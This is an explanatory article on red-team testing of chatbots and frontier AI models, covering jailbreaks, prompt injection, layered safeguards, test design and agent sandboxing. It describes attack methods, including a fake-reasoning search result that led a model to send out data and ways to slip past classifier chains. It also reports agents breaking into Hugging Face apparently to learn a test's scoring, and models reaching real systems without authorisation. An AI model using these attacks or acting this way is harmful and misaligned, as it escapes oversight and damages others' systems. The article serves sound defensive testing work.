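# Red-team testing of dialogue and frontier AI models before release, and its reuse from one version to the next

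## What red-team testing is and where it comes from

Red-team testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means attacking it to find out how someone could make it misbehave. Developers do much of this testing before release, and much of it concerns dialogue models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attackers may be the developer's staff, outside specialists, paid members of the public or other AI models. Developers use the findings to retrain the model, put filters around it and decide whether to release it.

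The official US definition of AI red-teaming, in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A 2023 presidential order on AI, since revoked, used the same words. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) called the order's definition "strikingly vague" because it does not specify which flaws count, who should attack and with what resources, or what happens to the findings. They compared six early campaigns and found that the organisers had settled these points very differently.

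Red-team testing means deliberately trying to make an AI model or product misbehave, in order to find and measure its weaknesses. The target is the model or product under attack, in one stated configuration. The configuration matters because the same model can behave quite differently with a filter in front of it than without one.

### Benchmarks, ability tests and audits

People also use the phrase for activities that answer other questions. An invented example shows the difference. A restaurant chain puts a chatbot on its website and trains the model to keep its house sauce recipe secret. A customer asks, "What goes into the house sauce?"

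A safety benchmark is a fixed list of test prompts with a fixed way of marking the answers. For the sauce, the list might hold 200 differently worded requests for the recipe, and the result would be the share that the chatbot refused. Every model gets the same list, so models are easy to compare, but the list covers only what its makers thought of. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, distinguishes red-team testing from benchmarking mainly because benchmarks measure harms that people have already described, while red-team testing can find new ones but takes far more human effort.

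The red-team tester starts with the same question and gets the same refusal. She then asks for a shopping list for forty portions, asks which allergies the sauce might set off, or puts the question in Welsh. She uses each refusal to decide what to try next. If the shopping list reveals the recipe, she has found a failure that nobody had listed.

A test of dangerous ability checks whether the model could produce a correct recipe if nothing held it back. The developer takes a helpful-only model, meaning a version trained to comply with requests, asks it for the recipe and has a cook try the result. If the sauce comes out wrong, someone who gets past the model's refusal can do the chain very little harm. Real tests cover subjects such as biology and hacking. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained versions of its models for malicious use and measured what those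 versions could do.

Developers do not always follow this distinction when they use the term "red teaming". In *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic described spending more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 with biosecurity experts, whom it taught to get past its models' refusals. Anthropic called this red teaming, though the work mainly tested the model's ability to help someone who wanted to do biological harm.

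Finally, an auditor checks conduct against a standard. In the restaurant chain's case, the auditor would check whether the company tested the chatbot before launch, as its own rules require, who signed off on the result, and whether anyone fixed the shopping-list failure and tested it again. The auditor may never use the chatbot. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

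### How developers make a dialogue model, and when testers attack it

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how such models are trained, often in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text from the internet. In the second, called fine-tuning, people judge the model's answers, and the developer trains it further to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model more useful and also teaches it to refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. The checkpoint that testers attack may differ from the model released to the public.

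Testing can begin during training. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Later, testers attack checkpoints that are close to final. OpenAI reported on two versions of GPT-4, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one it launched. It used the early version to show the risks before most of the repairs.

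The finished product is a different target from the model alone, because it adds standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its search chatbot, shows why testers need to attack both the model and the product. More than 20 of the company's specialists first attacked GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat itself in weekly rounds. The second group started from a list of known risks and still found new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

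Testing after launch is justified because users and threats keep changing, so no amount of work before release can anticipate every problem (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*).

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, which reports on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It is called a "system" card because it covers more than the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, for example, also covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring. It stated that image input and custom fine-tuning were out of scope, so its findings do not extend to them.

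### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak, one of two common kinds of attack, is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or set up to refuse. Suppose the sauce chatbot refuses to give a customer the recipe, and the customer asks instead for a scene from a play in which an old chef dictates it to an apprentice. If the chatbot writes the scene with the real recipe in it, the customer's second request was a jailbreak. When Microsoft tested the Phi-3 series, the larger models generally followed instructions better, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this skill may also make a model more vulnerable to carefully worded malicious instructions.

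Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that language models often struggle to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who sends an email containing a hidden instruction, which causes an assistant that summarises email to show its user a malicious link. In a harmless version, a newsletter contains a line in white text telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a pancake recipe, and the assistant does so. The term also covers users typing instructions meant to override those of the company running the product, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

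The pancake case shows why the two need separate tests. The assistant obeyed the wrong person, but its refusals didn't fail, because nothing in a pancake recipe is forbidden.

### From war games to AI agents

The "red" in "red team" comes from the Prussian army. In the war game it adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with red as the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates red-teaming itself to these American exercises of the 1960s. In them, colleagues played the enemy and attacked a plan.

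Computer security applied red teaming to working machines instead of plans. Between March 1972 and June 1973, a US Air Force team tried to break into Multics, an operating system that the Pentagon hoped would let users with different security clearances share one computer. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) concluded that the system was not secure enough for open use, though it was better designed than its contemporaries. They also stated that a "tiger team" of experts can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none, a limit that applies to every later form of red teaming.

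Members of the public were attacking chatbots before researchers organised people to do it as a test. Microsoft shut down its Tay chatbot after users manipulated it into offensive language. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) cited that episode in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, for which they hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to attack a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe. Workers earned points for offensive messages that the classifier passed as safe. The researchers then retrained it on those messages, and the workers tried again. Swearing soon stopped working, so the workers turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that take some knowledge of the world to recognise. About 18% of the offensive messages that people wrote without a classifier to beat contained profanity, compared with 1 to 3% of those written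 to fool one.

A year later the target changed from the filter to the chatbot. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked crowdworkers to goad dialogue models into unsafe replies over conversations of 14 turns, and collected 5,784 dialogues. Google used a similar task for its chatbot, described in *LaMDA* (2022), but instructed workers to give up on a conversation if ten exchanges had produced nothing unsafe, though a determined user could keep trying.

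Two papers widened the pool of attackers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one language model to write questions for another, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) had hundreds of crowdworkers attack models of several sizes.

In August of the same year, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it. The Frontier Model Forum puts their number at 41, while the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives more than 50. Unlike crowdworkers, they had specialist knowledge of fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, so they could recognise dangerous answers that a layperson would miss. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, then versions with safeguards still in development. It described the exercise as useful for insight but not a comprehensive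 evaluation of the risks.

Developers then connected models to tools, creating agents that could search, read mail, run code and act on a user's behalf. A stranger can attack an agent without ever talking to it, by leaving text where the agent will read it. This is a form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about prompt injection as early as September 2022, and agents made it a practical danger.

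They also reopened an argument about what red-team testers should attack. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports the objection that typing clever prompts is more like stress testing than the work of a security red team. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, add that real attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. Microsoft's experience supports them. Its testers found a way to reach internal resources through an outdated video component in an AI video-processing product, a flaw they could not have found by prompting the model. Prompt-only testing is still useful for assessing a model, but it reveals much less about an agent with access to somebody's files.

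By 2026 both the attacker and the target could be automated systems. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes automated red teaming through self-play, in which models train by competing with each other. It also cites a March 2026 exercise in which the evaluation group METR attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

### Finding and measuring

A red-team campaign can look for unknown failures or measure how often a known kind of failure occurs, and these two aims favor different designs. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to do both in one campaign and to reduce the harms as well.

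Testers looking for unknown failures should be free to follow hunches, drop unproductive lines of attack and concentrate on promising ones. Because they pick the attempts that look likely to work, their tally of failures is a poor guide to how often the model fails. For example, Dinan and colleagues' first classifier scored 83 on ordinary Wikipedia comments, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed insults and false alarms. It scored 0 on the crowdworkers' attacks, because a message entered that collection only if it fooled the classifier. Neither score is the failure rate that users of a chatbot would encounter.

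To measure a model's failures, testers need to choose the attempts in advance, fix the number of tries and judge every result by the same standard. They also need to repeat each prompt, because a model can answer it differently each time. When Microsoft's testers checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times. Even 50 tries can be too few to find a rare failure. If a fault appears on average once in 100 independent tries, there is a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that 50 tries will miss it. It takes about 300 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

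Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. This leaves harder areas unexplored when the test is a search for failures, and fills the sample with one kind of failure when the test is a measurement.

It makes sense to search for problems before measuring them. Microsoft used examples from its weekly Bing Chat red-team rounds as seeds for larger measurement sets, and Xu and colleagues kept 191 of their dialogues out of training as a fixed test. Developers can use such a set to track a known problem from one model to the next, but they still have to search for problems it leaves out.

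Practitioners do not always distinguish between the two. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attacks, most of them doctoral students and few from industry. Twenty described the work as an open-ended search, and two as detecting content that fits labels fixed beforehand. Yet the main measures used by the first group included the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. In an open search, that rate rises with the attacker's skill as well as the model's weakness, so two teams can report very different rates for the same model.

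## The safeguards that are under test

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from producing harmful output. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it, such as standing instructions, filters that read the conversation and checks on the user's account. A commercial chatbot in 2026 usually has several of these. Safeguards fail in different ways, so a tester needs to know which ones are in place before choosing what to attack and what to count.

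### Prompts and sampling

The easiest safeguard to add is a prompt, a block of text that the model reads before every conversation. The restaurant chain might use one to tell its chatbot never to reveal what goes into the house sauce. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, and the instruction works only while the model gives it more weight than whatever the customer types next. A prompt can therefore offer very little protection. Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a model that had been given a prompt meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless, and found it not significantly harder to attack than the same model without the prompt.

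Developers still use prompts, often for rules they may want to change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a prompt that sets out when an agent must ask its user before acting, such as before making a payment. OpenAI keeps these rules in a standing message so that it can update them without retraining the model. Earlier models also relied on extra cautious prompting to stop them from overwriting a user's files, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the prompting. A tester should run the same attacks with and without the prompt, and also late in a long conversation, when the instruction is many pages back.

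Another early technique is to sample several answers and show the user only the safest. The model writes, for example, eight replies to the same message, and a second model scores each for safety. Google's LaMDA used a similar method in 2022, discarding candidates that scored below a safety threshold and choosing the best of those left.

Generating eight replies and showing the one with the highest score can reduce unsafe output as long as the replies vary. If each reply has an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, all eight are unsafe less than once in 10,000 times (0.3 to the power of 8). But if an attack raises the chance to 95%, all eight are unsafe about two times in three. The scoring model can also give an unsafe reply the highest score because it fails to detect the harm. A tester should count these two faults separately. Generating eight replies to show one also takes a lot of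 compute. The 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe classifiers, which need only one reply to check.

### Training on human judgements and written rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard way to train chatbots around 2022. People choose which of two answers they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then uses it to score the chatbot's answers and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human judgement is still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists choosing between answers among the tasks the company gives crowdworkers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

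A model trained this way resists requests that resemble the ones in its training. *GPT-Red* explains that collections of attacks are small, so a model trained on them can learn to resist their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A low failure rate on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

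An overall preference also gives the developer little idea of what was wrong with the rejected answer, which may have been insulting, false or the wrong length. For Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, DeepMind broke the judgement into 23 rules, including ones against threats, hateful comments and claiming to be a person. It asked participants to talk the chatbot into breaking a given rule, then had people label whether it had. DeepMind used those labels to train a rule-violation model, which estimates the probability that a reply breaks a given rule. It then trained Sparrow using both these estimates and a separate preference score. Participants who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for the prompted model it started from.

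Rules let the tester measure how often a chatbot breaks each one, but a chatbot can score perfectly on all 23 and still do harm that none of them mentions. The tester therefore has to look for harms the rules don't cover. The tester also has to check the rule-violation model against human judges, because training will reproduce that model's mistakes.

Anthropic's constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaced most of the human labels on harm with labels from a model. First, the model being trained answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle from a written list (the constitution) and rewrites the answer. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Those picks are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Anthropic still trains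 Claude towards the values in a written constitution. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to apply its written policies as they work through a problem before answering.

Training a model through self-criticism is far cheaper than paying people to read harmful text, but the model that judges the answers and the model being trained may miss the same problems. If neither recognises a shopping list for forty portions as a recipe, self-criticism will not correct the mistake. Testers should therefore concentrate on cases where people and the model interpret a principle differently, and should not rely solely on the same family of models to decide whether an attack worked.

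### The instruction hierarchy

Sparrow's rules and Claude's constitution cover what a model may do but don't settle whom it should obey, and prompt injection exploits this weakness. Developers now train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source. System text from the model's maker comes first, then text from the developer who built the product, then the user's messages, and last tool text, which includes web pages, files, emails and anything else the model fetches while working.

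The software labels each input with its rank. During training, the model learns to follow the higher-ranked input when two conflict. The newsletter with the hidden pancake request is tool text, so the model should summarise it without following the request.

But the model itself enforces this ranking, and it can misidentify the source of a text. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker writing a search result that imitated the target's private reasoning and included a made-up policy. The target treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

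The main measure for a tester is how often lower-ranked text changes what the model does. Testers should also report the share of legitimate tasks the model still completes, because a model that ignored every web page would be immune to instructions hidden there but useless for research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. About one in 480 of the hidden attacks therefore succeeded. That is a good result, but a scammer who sends the same email to many thousands of people could still succeed with some of them.

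### Safe completion

Early safety training taught models either to answer or to refuse. This works badly for questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. If asked which allergies the house sauce might set off, the chatbot would name the allergens but leave out the quantities and the method.

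Safe completions are harder to count than refusals because an answer can open with a warning, decline the worst part and still provide something useful. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested whether OpenAI's model would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes some runs in which the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. The substitution made the answer look safer, but the same approach could transfer to a harmful sequence. To measure this kind of failure, a tester has to judge what the answer would enable someone to do, which often takes an expert.

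### Classifiers around the model

Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers had a single classifier to fool in 2019. OpenAI describes a chain of them around GPT-6 Astra for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns one of these subjects at all.
2. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which category of threat the answer falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.
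3. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor the numbers inside the model while it writes. If these suggest that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has either cleared or blocked it.

An attacker can exploit the order of the stages. If the fast classifier alone decides which messages to pass on, a biology question that it mistakes for something else never reaches the reasoning model. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting any of several classifiers pass a message on. Testers should record results for each stage as well as for the whole chain, because the overall rate of missed attacks doesn't show which stage missed them. They should also send harmless requests to check whether the safeguards block legitimate use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those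 for earlier models. They also hindered legitimate users, and OpenAI let those users retry on a less capable model.

Patterns of internal activity differ between models, so an activation classifier trained for one model may be useless for another. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model.

### Checks on accounts and on the agent's actions

Someone could split a harmful project into 50 innocent-looking questions, each of which may pass the classifiers, so account-level checks look for a pattern across questions. When an account exceeds a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it using automated systems and sometimes staff. The company can then add monitoring, switch the account to stricter blocking, restrict its access to biology and cybersecurity help, or ban it. A business that resells access can attach an identifier to each of its users, so OpenAI can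 act against one person without cutting off the rest.

Account enforcement can't be tested one prompt at a time. The useful measurements are how much harmful help an account obtains before the system acts, whether the same person can start again with a new account, and how many honest security researchers the system catches by mistake. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool".

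Developers can also loosen safeguards for particular accounts. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security specialists more permissive access. On tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone can use a software flaw, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. This difference makes trusted accounts a target for theft. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use the programme.

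Another monitor looks for harmful actions that the user never asked for, such as deleting files or moving private data. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can pause the conversation, but it doesn't approve each step in advance, so the agent may do damage before the monitor intervenes. Its powers vary by product, and for some requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface (API), it can raise an alert but cannot pause anything. Testers should measure how long the monitor takes to intervene and repeat the test on every interface.

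### One model, two products: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Both have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. According to Anthropic, the difference between the products is their safeguards.

Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. If no classifier triggers, Fable 5 answers with its full ability. If one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, Anthropic sends the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. In the main API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though a developer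 can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

This explains why Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of writing exploits, while Fable 5, with identical weights, scores about the same as Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 score shows what someone could get by defeating the classifiers or stealing the weights, and the Fable 5 score shows what users get when they ask openly. Neither score measures how hard the classifiers are to defeat, so Anthropic had people inside and outside the company attack them. It concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

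The attack success rate of the whole product can be written as a sum. Let *c* be the share of attack attempts that the classifiers catch, *m* the success rate of the missed attempts against the strong model, and *f* the success rate of the caught attempts against the fallback model. Then:

attack success rate = (1 − *c*) × *m* + *c* × *f*

Suppose the classifiers catch 980 of 1,000 attempts. If half of the 20 missed attempts succeed, that makes 10 successes. The product sends the 980 caught attempts to a fallback model, Opus 4.8, and if 5% of them succeed there, that adds 49, for a total of 59. On the API's default setting, no model answers a caught request, so the total is 10.

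The 59 successes are not equally serious, because Opus 4.8 can give less dangerous help, so a tester should report the two kinds separately. The tester should also avoid measuring *m* on all 1,000 attempts, because an attack has to be well disguised to get past the classifiers. That disguise may either help the attack against the model or garble the request so badly that the answer is worthless.

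Anthropic's biology experts worked mostly with an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's knowledge. Some automated biology tests used the finished model. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

Some fixes apply to only one product. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and largely dealt with this by changing the prompt in its claude.ai app. A company that builds its own app on the API writes its own prompt, so it can't rely on that fix. Safeguards can also change within days. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it because the classifiers for AI development now behaved differently. A report of a test result for "Fable 5" should therefore include the interface, the settings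 and the date.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to send risky requests to a weaker model, whereas OpenAI relies more on varying what the same model will do for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in passages quoted by the blog thezvi, describes safeguards against misuse by people and against unauthorised actions by the model during legitimate work. OpenAI adjusted the threshold for refusing high-risk requests after finding the model less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra. At launch, it planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small group with separate approval, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

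These settings affect comparisons between versions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, although OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra better at exploiting browser flaws. The more capable model was released with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers trying to extract the model's private reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model had its own safeguards in place, so the drop reflects the model and its safeguards together.

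SecureBio's tests come closer to separating the two. Its researchers ran the DNA-screening task on GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on.

| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biology safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| First version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

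With the classifiers off, the first version hardly ever refused, though earlier OpenAI models had refused every time under the same conditions. Anyone who tested only the production versions would have missed this fault, because those versions always refused. SecureBio reported it before release, and OpenAI supplied the updated version. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals matter even when the classifiers work, because an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. A tester with access only to the model without classifiers would have wrongly predicted that the public could get this help just by asking.

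OpenAI tests its models both with and without production safeguards, so it is easy to quote the wrong number. Its standard jailbreak tests leave the safeguards out, because the company wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks, which can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, attacked GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place.

Even correctly labelled scores may not be comparable. On OpenAI's biology test, GPT-6 Astra's model-level safety score for severe requests was 0.998 out of 1. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. The results differ because SecureBio used its own list of requests and its own judgement of which ones to refuse, not because the safeguards made the model worse.

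## Planning a test campaign

Before anyone attacks the model, the team decides which harms to look for, which attacker to imitate, which target and checkpoint to attack, what will count as success and when to stop. It helps to make these choices in that order, because each one narrows the next.

Suppose the restaurant chain moves its chatbot into customer service, where it answers complaints, reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $50 without staff approval.

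### Harms and attackers

Microsoft's red team starts with the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on more than 80 test operations, argue that this is more likely to find real risks than starting from a particular kind of attack. For the restaurant chain, the worst outcome is probably a diner with a nut allergy eating the wrong dish, followed by a stranger learning a customer's home address and fraudsters receiving refunds. A leak of the sauce recipe is a minor worry compared with these.

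The same model can be fairly harmless in a creative writing assistant and dangerous in a tool that summarises patient records, two uses that Bullwinkel and colleagues compare. A model's limits also make some tests pointless. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of ordinary characters, cannot follow instructions written in it.

For each harm, the team then describes an attacker's aim, skill, access and budget. The allergy case doesn't need an attacker. An honest customer asks whether a dish contains nuts, and the assistant confidently gives the wrong answer. For this reason, Microsoft's testers imitate ordinary users as well as malicious ones.

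The refund fraudster has a customer account and some patience, but no access to the model's weights, and so cannot use them to calculate the most effective input. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simpler techniques often work just as well. One model they tested usually refused illegal requests that were typed but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. A plan should therefore list every channel the attacker can use, which for this assistant means chat, photos and email.

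A budget keeps testers' imitation of an attacker realistic. If each fraudulent refund brings in at most $50, an attack that costs $5,000 to develop has to work at least 100 times to recover that cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to testing for dangerous abilities, advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversary could realistically achieve. If that adversary is a well-funded group seeking help with a weapon, the testers' effort may include removing the model's safety training altogether.

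### Target and checkpoint

Testing a helpful-only model shows what an attacker could get if every refusal failed. Testing the model with its safety training but no filters shows how well that training resists attack. Testing the full product shows what a customer could get today. The restaurant chain rents its model from a developer and will mostly test the full product, since that is what fraudsters will attack.

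Many real targets fall somewhere between these. In hacking tests in 2026, Anthropic ran Claude models without the usual classifiers and monitoring but with their safety training intact. OpenAI (2026) ran a similar test without its production classifiers and also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. According to Anthropic, when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, they used the programming interfaces instead of the finished products and relaxed some of the outside filters. "Without safeguards" could describe any of these set-ups, so a plan should list each safeguard and whether it is on.

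Testers should attack the checkpoint that the developer will release, or one very close to it. Some developers start testing earlier, on a nearby checkpoint, and use automated measurements to check that later training hasn't changed the model too much. The Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable. SecureBio's DNA-screening tests showed that refusals can change greatly from one version to the next.

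A sensible compromise is to search for failures on an early checkpoint and repeat the important tests on the final one. The Forum estimates that testing a model for a specific dangerous skill takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive it, and longer if they find something worrying. The plan therefore needs a date after which nobody changes the model without telling the testers.

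### Defining success

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the threat model a formal definition, so that testers can say exactly what a success rate measures. They write it as M = (*s*, 𝒟, 𝒞):

- *s* is the success criterion. It takes a harmful request *P* and the model's response *R*, and returns 1 if the response counts as the behaviour the testers are looking for and 0 if it doesn't.
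- 𝒟 is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one.
- 𝒞 is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge, and whether the attacker can practise on the target itself or only on another model.

*P* is the plain request, before the attacker disguises it. If the attacker gets one try at each goal, the quantity of interest is the attack success probability:

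α = E[*s*(*R*; *P*)], with *P* drawn from 𝒟 and *R* obtained under 𝒞

α is the average value of *s*, or the chance that a goal picked at random from 𝒟 succeeds. Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a finite list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge in place of *s*. The attack success rate they report is an estimate of α, and it can be wrong if the list is unrepresentative or the judge makes mistakes.

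For refund fraud at the restaurant chain, the three parts might look like this, with *R* including any refund the assistant issues:

| Part | Definition | What the testers use |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The assistant issues a refund that the chain's written policy forbids | A program that checks refunds against orders, with a manager ruling on unclear cases |
| 𝒟 | 60% claims for meals never ordered, 30% second refunds for the same meal, 10% refunds on someone else's order | 300 written goals in the same proportions |
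| 𝒞 | A customer with an ordinary account and no technical training, who has one conversation of up to 20 messages per goal | Testers with ordinary accounts and the same limits |

The proportions in 𝒟 can change the result a great deal. Suppose the fraud works 1% of the time for meals never ordered, 5% for second refunds and 30% for other people's orders. With the proportions above, the overall success rate is 5.1% (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30). If the testers had given each kind of fraud equal weight, it would be 12%, with no change in the assistant's behaviour. The chain should take the proportions from its records of past fraud, or state that they are a guess.

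A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". They also note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal. By that standard, the assistant would be rated perfectly safe if it refused every refund, including those the chain owes.

The team should settle the criterion before testing, because testers may be tempted to reinterpret a borderline case once they know the result. Some developers preregister their tests, writing down the questions, procedure, scoring and analysis in advance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that preregistration can be too rigid, since testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. The restaurant chain could allow changes but date each one, give the reason and report the results under both the old and new rules.

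### When to stop, and who decides

Testers measuring a success rate should choose the number of attempts in advance. If they check the rate after every batch and stop the first time it falls below 5%, they will sometimes pass an assistant whose true rate is higher. A search for unknown failures has no natural end, so the team stops when time runs out or when new attempts produce only variations on known failures.

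Results also go out of date. The Forum notes that people often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities soon after its release, and suggests that developers specify when to test again.

People who built a product and want to launch it have a reason to stop testing early. According to the Forum, most frontier developers therefore keep their assessment teams separate from their development teams, and some also appoint reviewers to check the methods. The Forum also describes separating the testers from whoever makes the final decision, which protects the testers from pressure to meet a launch date. At Microsoft, product teams fix the risks that the red team finds.

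However, testers who are too distant from the developers may not know how a model was trained, and so may fail to bring out its full abilities. The Forum therefore also advises testers to work closely with the people who did the later stages of training. A restaurant chain with no red team could borrow testers from another department, let them question the developers freely, and leave the launch decision to a named director.

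### Isolating agents under test

An agent can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A test of dangerous ability often has to run without production safeguards, so the test environment has to provide the protection. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers to measure its agents' full hacking ability, which also removed protection against what the agents might do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, preliminary experiments after the incident found that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall below 1% of its baseline when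 they ran with the prompt and software of OpenAI's coding product.

Testers usually run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run code without reaching other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for hacking tests by its own staff and outside partners. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model's own interface. Testers keep the access keys outside the sandbox and check its configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

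Anthropic wrote these rules after its own failures in three incidents, which it disclosed in July. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that may turn out to be false. The wording is part of the target's configuration, so testers should record it with the results.

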